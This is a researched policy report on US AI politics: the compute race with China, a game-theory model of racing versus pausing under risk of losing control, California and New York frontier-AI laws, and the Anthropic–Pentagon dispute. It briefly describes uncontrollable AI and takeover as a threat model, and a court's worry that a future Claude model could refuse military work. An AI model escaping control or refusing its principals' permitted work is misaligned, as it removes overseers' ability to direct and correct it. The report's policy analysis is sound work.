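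China is building data centers quickly. It has about 24 gigawatts in operation and another 50 or so under construction or announced, while the United States has 56 in operation, according to Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026), a Hungarian report that cites the research firm SemiAnalysis. Chinese builders typically finish a site in 12 to 18 months, compared with 18 to 24 for American builders.

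China is short of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that one of the country's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing capacity of 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and expects that to reach 141,000 by early 2028. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that the present figure is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center. Nvidia's newest chips are also about 2.5 times as efficient, so a Chinese site with the same power supply would do only 40% as much computing. Epoch AI does not expect China to close the gap this decade. In another analysis, it calculated that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as its domestic supply in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

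Chinese companies can use more computing power than Huawei's own sites provide, because they also import chips and rent foreign ones over the internet. The Russian news site ServerNews reports that the Institute for Progress expects China's total to rise from the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s in 2026 to 8.8 million in 2027. American-designed chips would provide about 65% of the 2027 total. China is therefore far behind the United States in the computing power needed to make AI models, although its models are close behind.

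It is harder to judge whether China would stop. President Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI was a strategic technology, though he also spoke of "unprecedented risks". Alibaba's chief executive has announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. None of this suggests that China would halt because the United States did.

Chinese developers do face rules, however. Since 2023 the government has required security assessments of AI services offered to the public, and Baidu waited roughly six months for approval of its chatbot. Regulators dropped a plan for blanket licensing, and later approved more than 40 models in half a year. The rules mainly serve political control, and a government that censors chatbots may still refuse to limit their capabilities. China's behavior during a race is also weak evidence of what it would accept in the reciprocal agreement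 that treaty supporters propose.

### Do rules slow American developers?

Cruz's European comparison is weak evidence about AI. The European Union's AI law came into force only in 2024, after the American and European economies had been diverging for three decades. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, whom Abiri cites, blames Europe's technology gap mostly on shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration and rigid labor markets. But she accepts that digital rules impose real costs, especially on small firms.

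Abiri goes further and argues that good rules can speed up innovation. Britain's financial regulator cut the average time to authorization by 40% with a "sandbox", in which companies test products under supervision. In the United States, the median review of a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. These examples show that a well-run regulator is faster than a badly run one, but a race proponent would compare it with no regulator. A 9.9-month review would also last longer than the average American lead over China. Abiri also cites a survey in which investors asked for clear rules, but it was about digital assets, not AI. And he concedes that the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis, added more than $50 billion a year to banks' costs.

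Neither Cruz nor Abiri measures how many months a safety rule would delay a leading AI company. The delay must vary greatly with the rule. Publishing a safety plan takes little time. A month of mandatory testing before release would use up a seventh of a seven-month lead, and less if the company kept training its next model in the meantime. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill has no fixed end and could use up the whole lead. So the argument is convincing against a unilateral pause, but much less so against the testing and reporting rules that most legislators have in mind.

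Industry leaders accept the distinction, at least in public. At Cruz's hearing, Sam Altman of OpenAI favored "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", according to Tech Policy Press, though he thought federal AI standards were unnecessary. Cruz later proposed a sandbox, which the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz* describes as a way to let developers use AI where outdated federal rules get in the way. He therefore wants the British device mainly to relax rules.

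### Is the speed worth the risk?

Supporters of the race with China expect a lead in AI to deter enemies without a fight, as military superiority can. They also argue that researchers must work with the most advanced models to learn to make them safe, and that delaying those models through regulation also delays this research.

Abiri replies that haste makes Americans less secure, and he orders the dangers by how soon they might arrive. Automated propaganda and hacking come first. Biological weapons come next, as models make expert knowledge available to small groups. The last danger is AI that nobody can control and that people could not recall once it was loose.

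A committed race proponent could accept the most immediate of these risks in order to win, since a country can recover from a hacked company or a flood of fake news. The risk of biological weapons is harder to accept, and here the White House has decided that the protection a rule offers outweighs its burden. The Action Plan would require every institution that receives federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, and it calls for enforcement rather than reliance on voluntary promises.

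The risk of theft also weakens the argument. In 2023, a hacker stole details of OpenAI's technology. If a rival can steal finished models, faster American development helps the rival too, and a rule that requires companies to secure their models protects the American lead.

### How the race frame limits rules

Abiri's larger complaint is that the race frame changes the debate. People can normally disagree reasonably about a safety rule's cost and design. Once politicians describe AI as a matter of national survival, they make leniency seem like the only patriotic choice. Companies have adopted this argument. In 2025 OpenAI told the White House that a patchwork of AI rules could undermine American leadership, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the government instead. Google asked for preemption, a federal rule that overrides state laws, on similar grounds.

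The same frame weakens international rules. American officials reject binding limits because they expect authoritarian governments to ignore them, and Chinese officials suspect that such limits are meant to contain China. The remaining international commitments are mostly voluntary. Abiri writes that the declaration 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 firmly committed them only to meet again. Each government can then cite the other's lack of binding limits as a reason to reject them itself, a result Abiri calls "mutually assured deregulation".

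He may overstate the effect of framing AI policy as a race. Large companies and free-market Republicans opposed technology rules long before ChatGPT, and would probably oppose AI rules even if China had no AI industry. For them, the race may be a better argument for a position they already held.

The best reply to Abiri uses his own evidence. If dangerous capabilities spread within months, American restraint cannot keep them from the rest of the world, and Americans would only encounter them later and less prepared. The Action Plan makes a similar point, stating that because the United States leads, the risks in American models are a preview of what adversaries will soon have. That is a good reason to stay ahead, but the preview is useful only if someone examines the models, so the plan tells federal experts to work with developers to evaluate their models for security risks.

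### The race as a game

Game theory can show how much of the disagreement depends on a judgment about how bad it would be to lose control of AI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) models two countries that each choose to race toward superintelligence or to pause for safety. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2025 statement calling for a prohibition.

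Suppose that the United States and China are equally capable, and that winning safely is worth 100 points and losing safely is worth nothing. A country that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control. Suppose first that this disaster would take 100 points from each country. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely, for an expected score of 50. If only the United States races, its chance of winning rises to 82%, and its expected score is 0.82 × (0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 100), or about 57. China wins the other 18% of the time but is also harmed if the United States loses control, so its expected score is about 6. In the table, the American score comes first in each pair.

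| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States pauses | 50, 50 | 6, 57 |
| United States races | 57, 6 | 28, 28 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the race argument describes it well. The United States scores higher by racing whether China holds back (57 instead of 50) or races (28 instead of 6), and the same is true for China. So both race and score 28, when both would have scored 50 by holding back.

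Now suppose that losing control costs each country 500 points, and change nothing else.

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States pauses | 50, 50 | −43, 8 |
| United States races | 8, −43 | −33, −33 |

If China pauses, the United States now does better to pause too, because racing would cut its score from 50 to 8. A mutual pause is therefore stable even without goodwill. But a mutual race is also stable, because a country that stops alone falls from −33 to −43, so each country must trust, or be able to check, that the other has stopped. By Roussel and colleagues' formula, a mutual pause becomes stable once losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. Pausing while the other country races is the better choice only above about 8.9 times. If the loser still received 30% of the winner's benefits, the threshold for a mutual pause would fall to about 0.8, which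 suggests that a promise to share the gains could help secure an agreement.

These results depend on an odd definition of a pause. In the model, a paused country can still build superintelligence, more slowly and with no risk, whereas under a treaty ban nobody builds it. If a paused country instead cannot win, and each side values a world without superintelligence at 50 points, a mutual pause is stable once losing control is about 2.3 times as bad as victory is good. But a country never gains by pausing alone, however bad losing control would be, because the other country takes the same gamble anyway. (It could gain if two racers created more danger than one, which the model leaves out.) The corrected model is therefore an argument for a treaty and against a halt by one country.

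The 15% figure comes from surveys in which experts disagreed widely. In the model, it also determines how much speed a country gains by racing, so a safer race is always a slower one. If the risk is 5% instead, the threshold for a mutual pause rises from 1.6 to 2.9, while the threshold for pausing alone falls from 8.9 to 5.2. The threshold for pausing alone falls because the model ties speed to risk. In reality, a company might gain a great deal of speed by taking a small risk.

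The assumption that the rivals are equal is also a simplification. If one country is far ahead, it has little to fear from a mutual pause, but the country behind has more to gain by cheating. With an overwhelming American lead, China's threshold for joining a mutual pause rises from 1.6 to about 4.2. Getting far ahead before negotiating could therefore make the United States more willing to pause and China less willing.

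Governments also act on the danger they perceive, which may differ from the actual danger. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are growing more concerned, and cite Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and the institutes that several governments founded to test AI. But Trump revoked that order in 2025, and in September 2026 he called an AI takeover a hoax. Someone who believes that expects almost no harm from losing control of AI, so for them the race is again a prisoner's dilemma.

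### Rivalry without deregulation

The race argument appeals to Republicans partly because it combines several commitments they already held. One is deregulation. On the day of Cruz's hearing, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), the largest American business lobby, praised his "light touch" approach and, like him, cited the growth of the internet. Another is military strength, since the Action Plan treats technological dominance as necessary for national security. A third is an old distrust of international bodies. The plan says that many efforts at the United Nations and elsewhere promote burdensome rules and foreign cultural agendas, and it calls for countering Chinese influence there.

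Some of the plan has no evident connection with China, such as the instruction for a federal standards agency to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risks. Concern about China gives a Democrat no reason to take the Republican side in these domestic disputes.

Rivalry with China can equally justify more regulation. The same plan calls for new export controls on the parts of chipmaking machines, and for ways to verify where advanced chips are. Both would restrict American companies to slow a rival. Anthropic also cites the rivalry to argue for tighter controls, and Cantwell used it to argue for public investment. China requires security reviews while racing to develop AI. Competition makes a country's relative position important, but whether a rule helps or hurts that position depends on the rule.

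Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, and should therefore make that lead as large as possible. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organization GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer. Qian thinks fear keeps changing what counts as enough. When the gap in models looks comfortable, people point to China's electricity or its engineers. But much of China's electricity goes to industry, and electricity cannot replace missing chips. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Without an agreed number, people can use "get ahead first" to justify postponing regulation however far ahead the United States is.

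## AI laws in the states, from unanimous votes to party-line votes

State legislatures have regulated AI since 2019, by votes ranging from unanimous to party-line. These votes are better evidence of the extent of agreement than polls are, because legislators have to accept or reject a particular rule.

### What legislators wanted before ChatGPT

In December 2021, almost a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Jacobson and colleagues emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators. They received responses from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2%.

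Most respondents (65%) said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. And 73% called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern, including 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans.

Democrats and Republicans disagreed about the government's role. Among Democrats, 67% supported formal regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Another 53% of Republicans wanted the government to monitor companies and offer incentives, and 8% wanted companies to regulate themselves. Republicans were also about 31 points less supportive of building the government's expertise in AI.

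Party differences over particular uses of AI followed older disputes. Among Democrats, 51% thought the risks of police AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 18% of Republicans. For autonomous weapons, the shares were 65% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans. The parties had no older dispute over self-driving cars, and similar shares of Democrats (28%) and Republicans (31%) thought the risks outweighed the benefits.

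Only about 43 of the survey's respondents were Democrats, so their 67% could be off by about 14 points through chance alone. With so few respondents, the lack of a significant difference on regulating now doesn't prove that the parties agreed. Legislators who answer a survey about AI may also care more about it than their colleagues do, and nobody from California or Texas took part.

### Four early laws

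One of the study's four legislative cases is Idaho, which in 2019 became the first state to pass a law on pretrial risk assessment, software that helps judges decide whether to release a defendant before trial. The sponsor, Republican Greg Chaney, originally wanted proof that such tools were free of bias. Supporters warned of racial bias, and opponents replied that the problem was speculative. A defense attorneys' association argued that the existing bail system was the real injustice and that the bill would make it harder to fix.

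The bill barely got out of committee. Chaney then dropped the bias requirement and argued for transparency instead. The final version opened all documents about the tools to public inspection, with no exception for trade secrets, and Idaho's heavily Republican legislature passed it unanimously. The bill passed largely because Chaney had redefined the problem. It also helped that bail insurers, whose business the software threatened, helped draft the bill. The American Civil Liberties Union told legislators about a lawsuit over algorithms in Idaho's Medicaid program, which interested some who had opposed the bill and let them see it as a limit on government technology in general.

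In Illinois the policy tool mattered most. A 2019 law, passed with support from both parties, required employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to review video interviews. Under an amendment that legislators considered in 2021, employers that let AI alone decide whom to interview in person would have to report the race and ethnicity of applicants and hires to the state. Representative Wheeler, a Republican, defended the amendment as a minimal burden, with no fee or certification. A small group of Republicans in each chamber voted against it, and some critics called the reporting an unacceptable burden on small businesses. The amendment also brought race into the debate, so the change in policy tool may not fully explain the opposition.

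Colorado's 2021 law on insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote. It required insurers to test their own systems for discrimination and report the results. Jacobson and colleagues stress that twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups testified for the bill, while ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed it or asked for radical changes. No academics testified. The hearing therefore repeated a familiar dispute between business and its critics over racial discrimination.

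A year later Colorado regulated facial recognition, and more Republicans voted for that bill than for the insurance bill, including some who had spoken against the earlier one. Six academics testified or sent statements, all in favor. Only two witnesses opposed the bill, one from a security industry group and one from Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition software. A police chiefs' association favored a pause on new purchases. The bill covered schools as well as police, which kept the debate from becoming another argument about crime.

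The facial recognition law was also the stricter of the two. It stopped police and public schools from acquiring new systems, while the insurance law relied on self-testing without enforcement. Stricter laws therefore don't always get fewer Republican votes. Jacobson and colleagues attribute the Republican support for the facial recognition law to the academics and to divisions among the technology's users. But that law regulated the government, while the insurance law regulated private companies. Conservatives who oppose rules for insurers may welcome limits on state surveillance regardless of who testifies. Four cases are too few to separate these explanations.

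The study also covered only laws that passed. State legislatures considered roughly 150 AI bills from 2019 to 2022, and Jacobson and colleagues found only 19 enacted measures specifically about AI, most of which promoted or studied it. Sponsors of failed bills may have switched their emphasis from bias to transparency, as Chaney did.

### Republican officials after ChatGPT

Support for AI regulation grew among local officials after ChatGPT appeared. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023. The share who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, so the partisan gap fell from 32 points to 16.

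The overall increase is well established, but it is less certain that the gap between the parties narrowed. The two surveys questioned different people, and the difference between the parties' increases was not statistically significant. Support for specific policies, such as a tax on robots or stronger antitrust law, also did not change significantly. Republican officials had come to accept regulation in principle but had not clearly moved toward supporting any particular rule.

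As in the legislator survey, the parties differed more over what to do about AI than over its dangers. Democrats and Republicans expected similar effects from AI on most subjects, but Democrats were more supportive of nearly every policy. The gap varied widely by policy, and was nearly three times as large for a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) as for rules to make AI systems "safe, robust, and fair". Hatz and colleagues found no significant party difference on stricter data privacy rules, which 80% of officials favored.

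### California's veto and its second attempt

Bills on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) are a harder test of these patterns. They address a new problem, catastrophic accidents or misuse, but they also regulate some of the richest companies in the country.

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. Any company that spent $100 million to train a model, or $10 million to modify one, would have had to test whether the model could enable critical harm, such as cyberattacks (CalMatters, 2024). The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) reported that developers would have submitted safety plans to the attorney general, who could have held them liable if a model they controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The bill also required a way to shut models down.

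The Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 to 1 in May, and the Assembly passed it by 48 to 15 in August. The Senate then approved the amended bill by 29 to 9. Senator Scott Wiener's office called that vote bipartisan in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. But Republican support was limited at some stages. All four sponsors were Democrats, and LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2024) shows that in one Assembly committee eight Democrats voted yes while the three Republicans did not vote.

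The decisive opposition came from Democrats. Eight of California's Democrats in Congress opposed the bill, as did Google and the open-source software developer Mozilla, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024). One of the eight, Zoe Lofgren, asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it, writing that it had "very little public safety benefit." Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

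Newsom gave two main reasons for his veto. Michigan Public (2024) reported that he thought the bill's "stringent" rules could burden California's AI companies in a global race, so the race argument had persuaded a Democrat too. He also objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which he feared would give the public a "false sense of security", according to KQED. Supporters of the bill thought he exaggerated the burden. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi argued that the bill mostly required developers to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it.

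Exactly a year later, Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53. It too covers only the largest models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or ten times the level at which the Sanders–Casar pause would apply, so Newsom's objection to singling out large models cannot have been decisive. The bigger change was that SB 53 relies on disclosure and drops SB 1047's broader liability for harm. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Wiener also gave up a requirement for outside audits, though he predicted that it could return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). The new approach came from a state report on frontier AI that Newsom had commissioned from academics after the veto,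 so the people making the case for regulation had changed too.

Since January 1, 2026, SB 53 has required frontier developers to publish a report on each new model and to notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send state officials summaries of the risks from models they use internally. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. Only the attorney general can seek these penalties, but employees can sue over retaliation for raising safety concerns.

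Republican support for SB 53 shrank as the bill grew stronger. The version the Senate passed in May 2025 mainly protected whistleblowers and included plans for a public computing center for researchers. Wiener added the disclosure rules on July 8. The table draws on roll calls from LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), Plural Policy's *Vote on SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2025) and FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025).

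| Date in 2025 | Chamber or committee | Total vote | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 28 | Senate | 37–0 | at least 7 yes |
| July 1 | Assembly judiciary committee | 12–0 | 3 yes |
| July 16 | Assembly privacy committee | 10–0 | 1 yes, 3 not voting |
| September 11 | Assembly privacy committee | 12–1 | 1 yes, 1 no, 2 not voting |
| September 12 | Assembly | 59–7 | at least 2 yes |

One Republican, Assemblymember Macedo, voted for the bill on July 1 and against it on September 11. Eight senators opposed it in the final Senate vote on September 13. Republicans held ten of the 40 seats, so that vote may have run close to party lines. Something similar happened in Illinois, where support from both parties weakened once a mild law gained a reporting requirement. Opposition in the California Assembly was still mild, since more members did not vote on final passage (14) than voted no.

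A year after Newsom signed SB 53, California was still deciding how to apply it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists open questions about which companies the law should cover, how detailed their safety plans must be and how officials should sort incident reports. The law lets companies design their own precautions and gives the state evidence to check them. That may be its main political advantage, because legislators can vote for it without deciding how dangerous AI is. It is also a limitation, because a company can comply fully while taking risks the public would reject. Singer and colleagues consider the law a first step and want California to strengthen independent evaluation.

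### New York's rewrite

New York's RAISE Act shows the same division among Democrats, but with much broader Republican support. Two Democrats, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, sponsored the bill, which required the largest developers to adopt safety plans and report incidents. The Senate passed it 58 to 1 and the Assembly 119 to 22 in June 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B*. The yes votes in each chamber exceeded the number of Democrats by more than a dozen, so at least that many Republicans must have voted for it.

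Republicans risked little with those votes. Democrats controlled both chambers and could have passed the bill alone, and minority members can support a popular idea without having to answer for the result. But Republicans could just as easily have voted no, as they did on Colorado's insurance bill.

Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, then proposed what City & State New York (2025) called "a complete rewrite". Her proposal differed so much from the sponsors' bill that talks seemed to have stalled. Legislative leaders won back some of what she had removed, and she signed the bill on December 19, 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it the next year to follow California's wording. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for repeat violations. The sponsors still celebrated, and the New York State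 Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) says they had won despite millions of dollars in industry lobbying.

Hochul signed the bill a week after President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). In January 2026 the state Senate passed the agreed amendments, again by 58 to 1, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026). The amendments softened an existing law, so even senators who disliked the law had a reason to vote for them, and the vote doesn't necessarily show that New York's Republicans defied the president. Hochul signed the final version on March 27, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026).

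In both states, Democratic legislators passed a stronger bill than their governor would accept. A governor is responsible for the whole state's economy, and California's depends heavily on technology companies. The industry also concentrates its lobbying most on governors, because a veto can block a bill that passed by a large majority. The four triggers explain little about this conflict within one party, since they concern what divides the two parties.

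### Republican-led states

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) identifies three states that have enacted frontier AI laws: California, New York and, most recently, Illinois. Democrats hold the governorship and both legislative chambers in all three. Although the institute is a center-right think tank, it calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point", because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. So part of the intellectual right accepts the approach, even though no Republican-led state has adopted it.

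Republican-led states have preferred limits on government use of AI and light requirements for business. Idaho opened its risk assessment tools to inspection, and Alabama barred police in 2022 from making an arrest based on facial recognition alone. A broader law that Utah passed in 2024 requires businesses to disclose, when a customer asks, that the customer is dealing with generative AI. It also created a state office that can temporarily relax rules for companies testing new products.

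Utah Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, tried to go further in early 2026 with a bill to make frontier developers publish safety plans, much as California does. The Trump White House opposed the bill, and it did not become law. The dispute was among Republicans, as the disputes over frontier AI in California and New York had been among Democrats.

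## How AI safety and AI companies acquired party labels

The phrase "AI safety" took on a party label in Washington between 2023 and 2025. In early 2026, President Trump attached one to the AI company Anthropic.

### One word for three problems

Researchers who feared that an advanced AI could pursue its own goals and destroy civilization began using the phrase "AI safety" in the mid-2010s, according to Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield*. Once police, lenders and employers adopted AI, other specialists warned that biased software could deny people loans, jobs or their freedom. After ChatGPT's release, companies added filters and extra training, known as guardrails, because a model that has learned from most of the internet can repeat its slurs and conspiracy theories or explain how to make a biological weapon. By 2024 "safety" could mean preventing catastrophe, reducing bias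 or filtering content.

These goals overlap in practice. Developers use much the same methods to train a model to refuse to give instructions for a biological weapon and to stop it from telling racist jokes. A conservative who regards the missing jokes as censorship may come to distrust all such training. Elon Musk went further and tried to reverse the meaning of "safety". He said that AI should not learn to say untrue things to avoid being politically incorrect. On that view, removing some guardrails makes AI safer.

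The complaint about bias has some basis. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) cites several studies in which language models leaned left on American political issues. But political bias is no reason to oppose testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

### From Biden's order to the order against "woke AI"

President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023, covered all three meanings. Its strongest provision used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets presidents direct industry for national security. This provision required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold California later adopted in SB 53, and to share their safety test results. Biden also told agencies to fight discrimination by algorithms in housing, hiring and criminal justice.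 The Commerce Department then set up an AI Safety Institute to test models and write guidance. Because these provisions were in a single order, a Republican who disliked the civil rights provisions had an easy reason to oppose all of it.

In February 2024, Google's Gemini image generator produced pictures of Black founding fathers and nonwhite soldiers in Nazi-era uniforms. Google had tuned it to show people of different races, a clumsy attempt to reduce bias that had nothing to do with preventing catastrophe. Google then stopped it from generating pictures of people. Government policy did not change, but many on the right took the images as proof that AI from the big companies was "woke".

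That July, Republicans promised in their party platform to repeal Biden's order, which they said "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI development. They said they would instead support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing." The platform's passage on AI did not mention catastrophic risk.

Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, which removed the basis for the reporting requirement. The practical loss was limited because the Commerce Department had proposed a rule for regular reports in September 2024 but never finished it. Three days later Trump signed a replacement order that called for AI free of "ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. An objection to the left's ideas about bias therefore helped end a reporting requirement about dangerous capabilities.

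The AI Safety Institute survived, but in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. Much of its work stayed the same. The center still arranged voluntary tests with American companies, and it concentrated on hacking and on biological and chemical weapons, which are close to the original concern of AI safety. Lutnick also gave it new tasks, such as evaluating rival countries' models and resisting foreign rules that burden American companies.

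Trump's order of July 23, 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, directs agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The order cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the founding fathers. Companies may still sell other models to everyone else. In December 2025 the administration moved to require vendors to measure political bias in models they sell to the government, according to a Reuters report that DiGiuseppe and Robison cite. Both presidents therefore wanted AI tested for bias, but Biden was mainly concerned with bias against groups of people and Trump with bias against political views.

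### Sacks and the charge of regulatory capture

Anthropic is a useful test case for how a company gets a party label because it sells AI to the government and also campaigns for AI regulation. Its dispute with the White House became public in October 2025, two weeks after California enacted SB 53, which the company had endorsed. 404 Media reported that co-founder Jack Clark published an essay describing AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also held it "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting startups, according to Pietsch's *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025).

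The tech right often accuses large companies of regulatory capture, meaning that they bend regulation to their own advantage. SB 53 is a poor example because most startups are exempt from its heaviest duties. Sacks has a better case about state laws in general, since a rich company can afford lawyers in 50 states and a startup may not be able to. Frightening predictions can also persuade a government to trust only a few large developers. In August 2026 Sacks repeated the charge on his podcast after the investor Gavin Baker gave a secondhand account that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the world's only private company (Fortune, 2026). A company can sincerely believe in a rule and still profit from it, so showing that Anthropic benefits would not settle whether the rule is good.

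Anthropic responded by stressing its agreement with the administration. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Gizmodo reported that Anthropic had backed Trump's AI Action Plan and that the White House had cited its statement as evidence of support. Amodei then published a long rebuttal that quoted Vice President JD Vance. 404 Media reported that Anthropic had promised the administration that its AI was not woke. But one of the company's most prominent defenders was LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman (Fortune, 2025). Hoffman is a major Democratic donor, so his support may have strengthened the label Anthropic was trying to shed.

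### The Pentagon and the "woke company"

The next dispute was about military use, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of it. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, under terms that forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, had granted the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That fall it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the ones on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

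On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", but that other vendors would never claim a veto over the department. He gave the company three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. Otherwise he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or force it to comply under the Defense Production Act, the law behind Biden's reporting rule.

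Amodei refused, arguing in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that current models are too unreliable to select and attack targets without a human. He argued that surveillance law has not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He also pointed out that Hegseth's threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential.

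On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and called it a "radical left, woke company". About an hour later Hegseth accused the company of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Neither man said that Claude gave biased answers. Critics had earlier used "woke" to complain about an image generator's pictures of the founding fathers, but Trump was now applying it to Anthropic's refusal to let the military use Claude for two purposes.

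The government formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on March 4. It had previously used that label only for companies from adversary nations, such as China's Huawei, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic at Risk of Huawei-Like Ban After Pentagon Punishment* (2026).

The Pentagon's case against Anthropic did not depend on calling the company left-wing. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company had wanted officials to call it in real time if they needed an exception to its limits. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, filed the only outside brief for the government in the appeal. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, the institute's lawyer, Thayer (2026), accepts that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but argues that a company whose product is embedded in military systems should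 not keep "a private veto over lawful operations", because voters cannot hold it to account.

Anthropic and the Pentagon may have been closer on the uses of AI than their language suggested. A Pentagon spokesman said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to WFMD, a Maryland radio station. OpenAI reached its own Pentagon deal hours after Trump's order and, after heavy criticism, said it would add stronger protections against the same two uses. A State Department official said Anthropic had wanted to keep control of what its restrictions meant, while OpenAI's deal relied on specific legal terms, Transformer reported. By that account, Anthropic and the Pentagon mainly disagreed about who would interpret the limits.

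Anthropic sued in two courts, under two laws, and the results conflict. In August Judge Rita Lin of the California court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. She noted that Michael had written to Amodei "we are very close here" on the day the designation arrived, and that officials later discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos. The government had also backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access a model after delivery. In September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. The majority held that the law is about "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude before delivery, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a future version would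 refuse to do military work.

The Pentagon may therefore bar Claude from its systems and from contractors' work for the department, but other federal agencies may use it. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October. The administration opposed the request (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026), but Morse expects the court to grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

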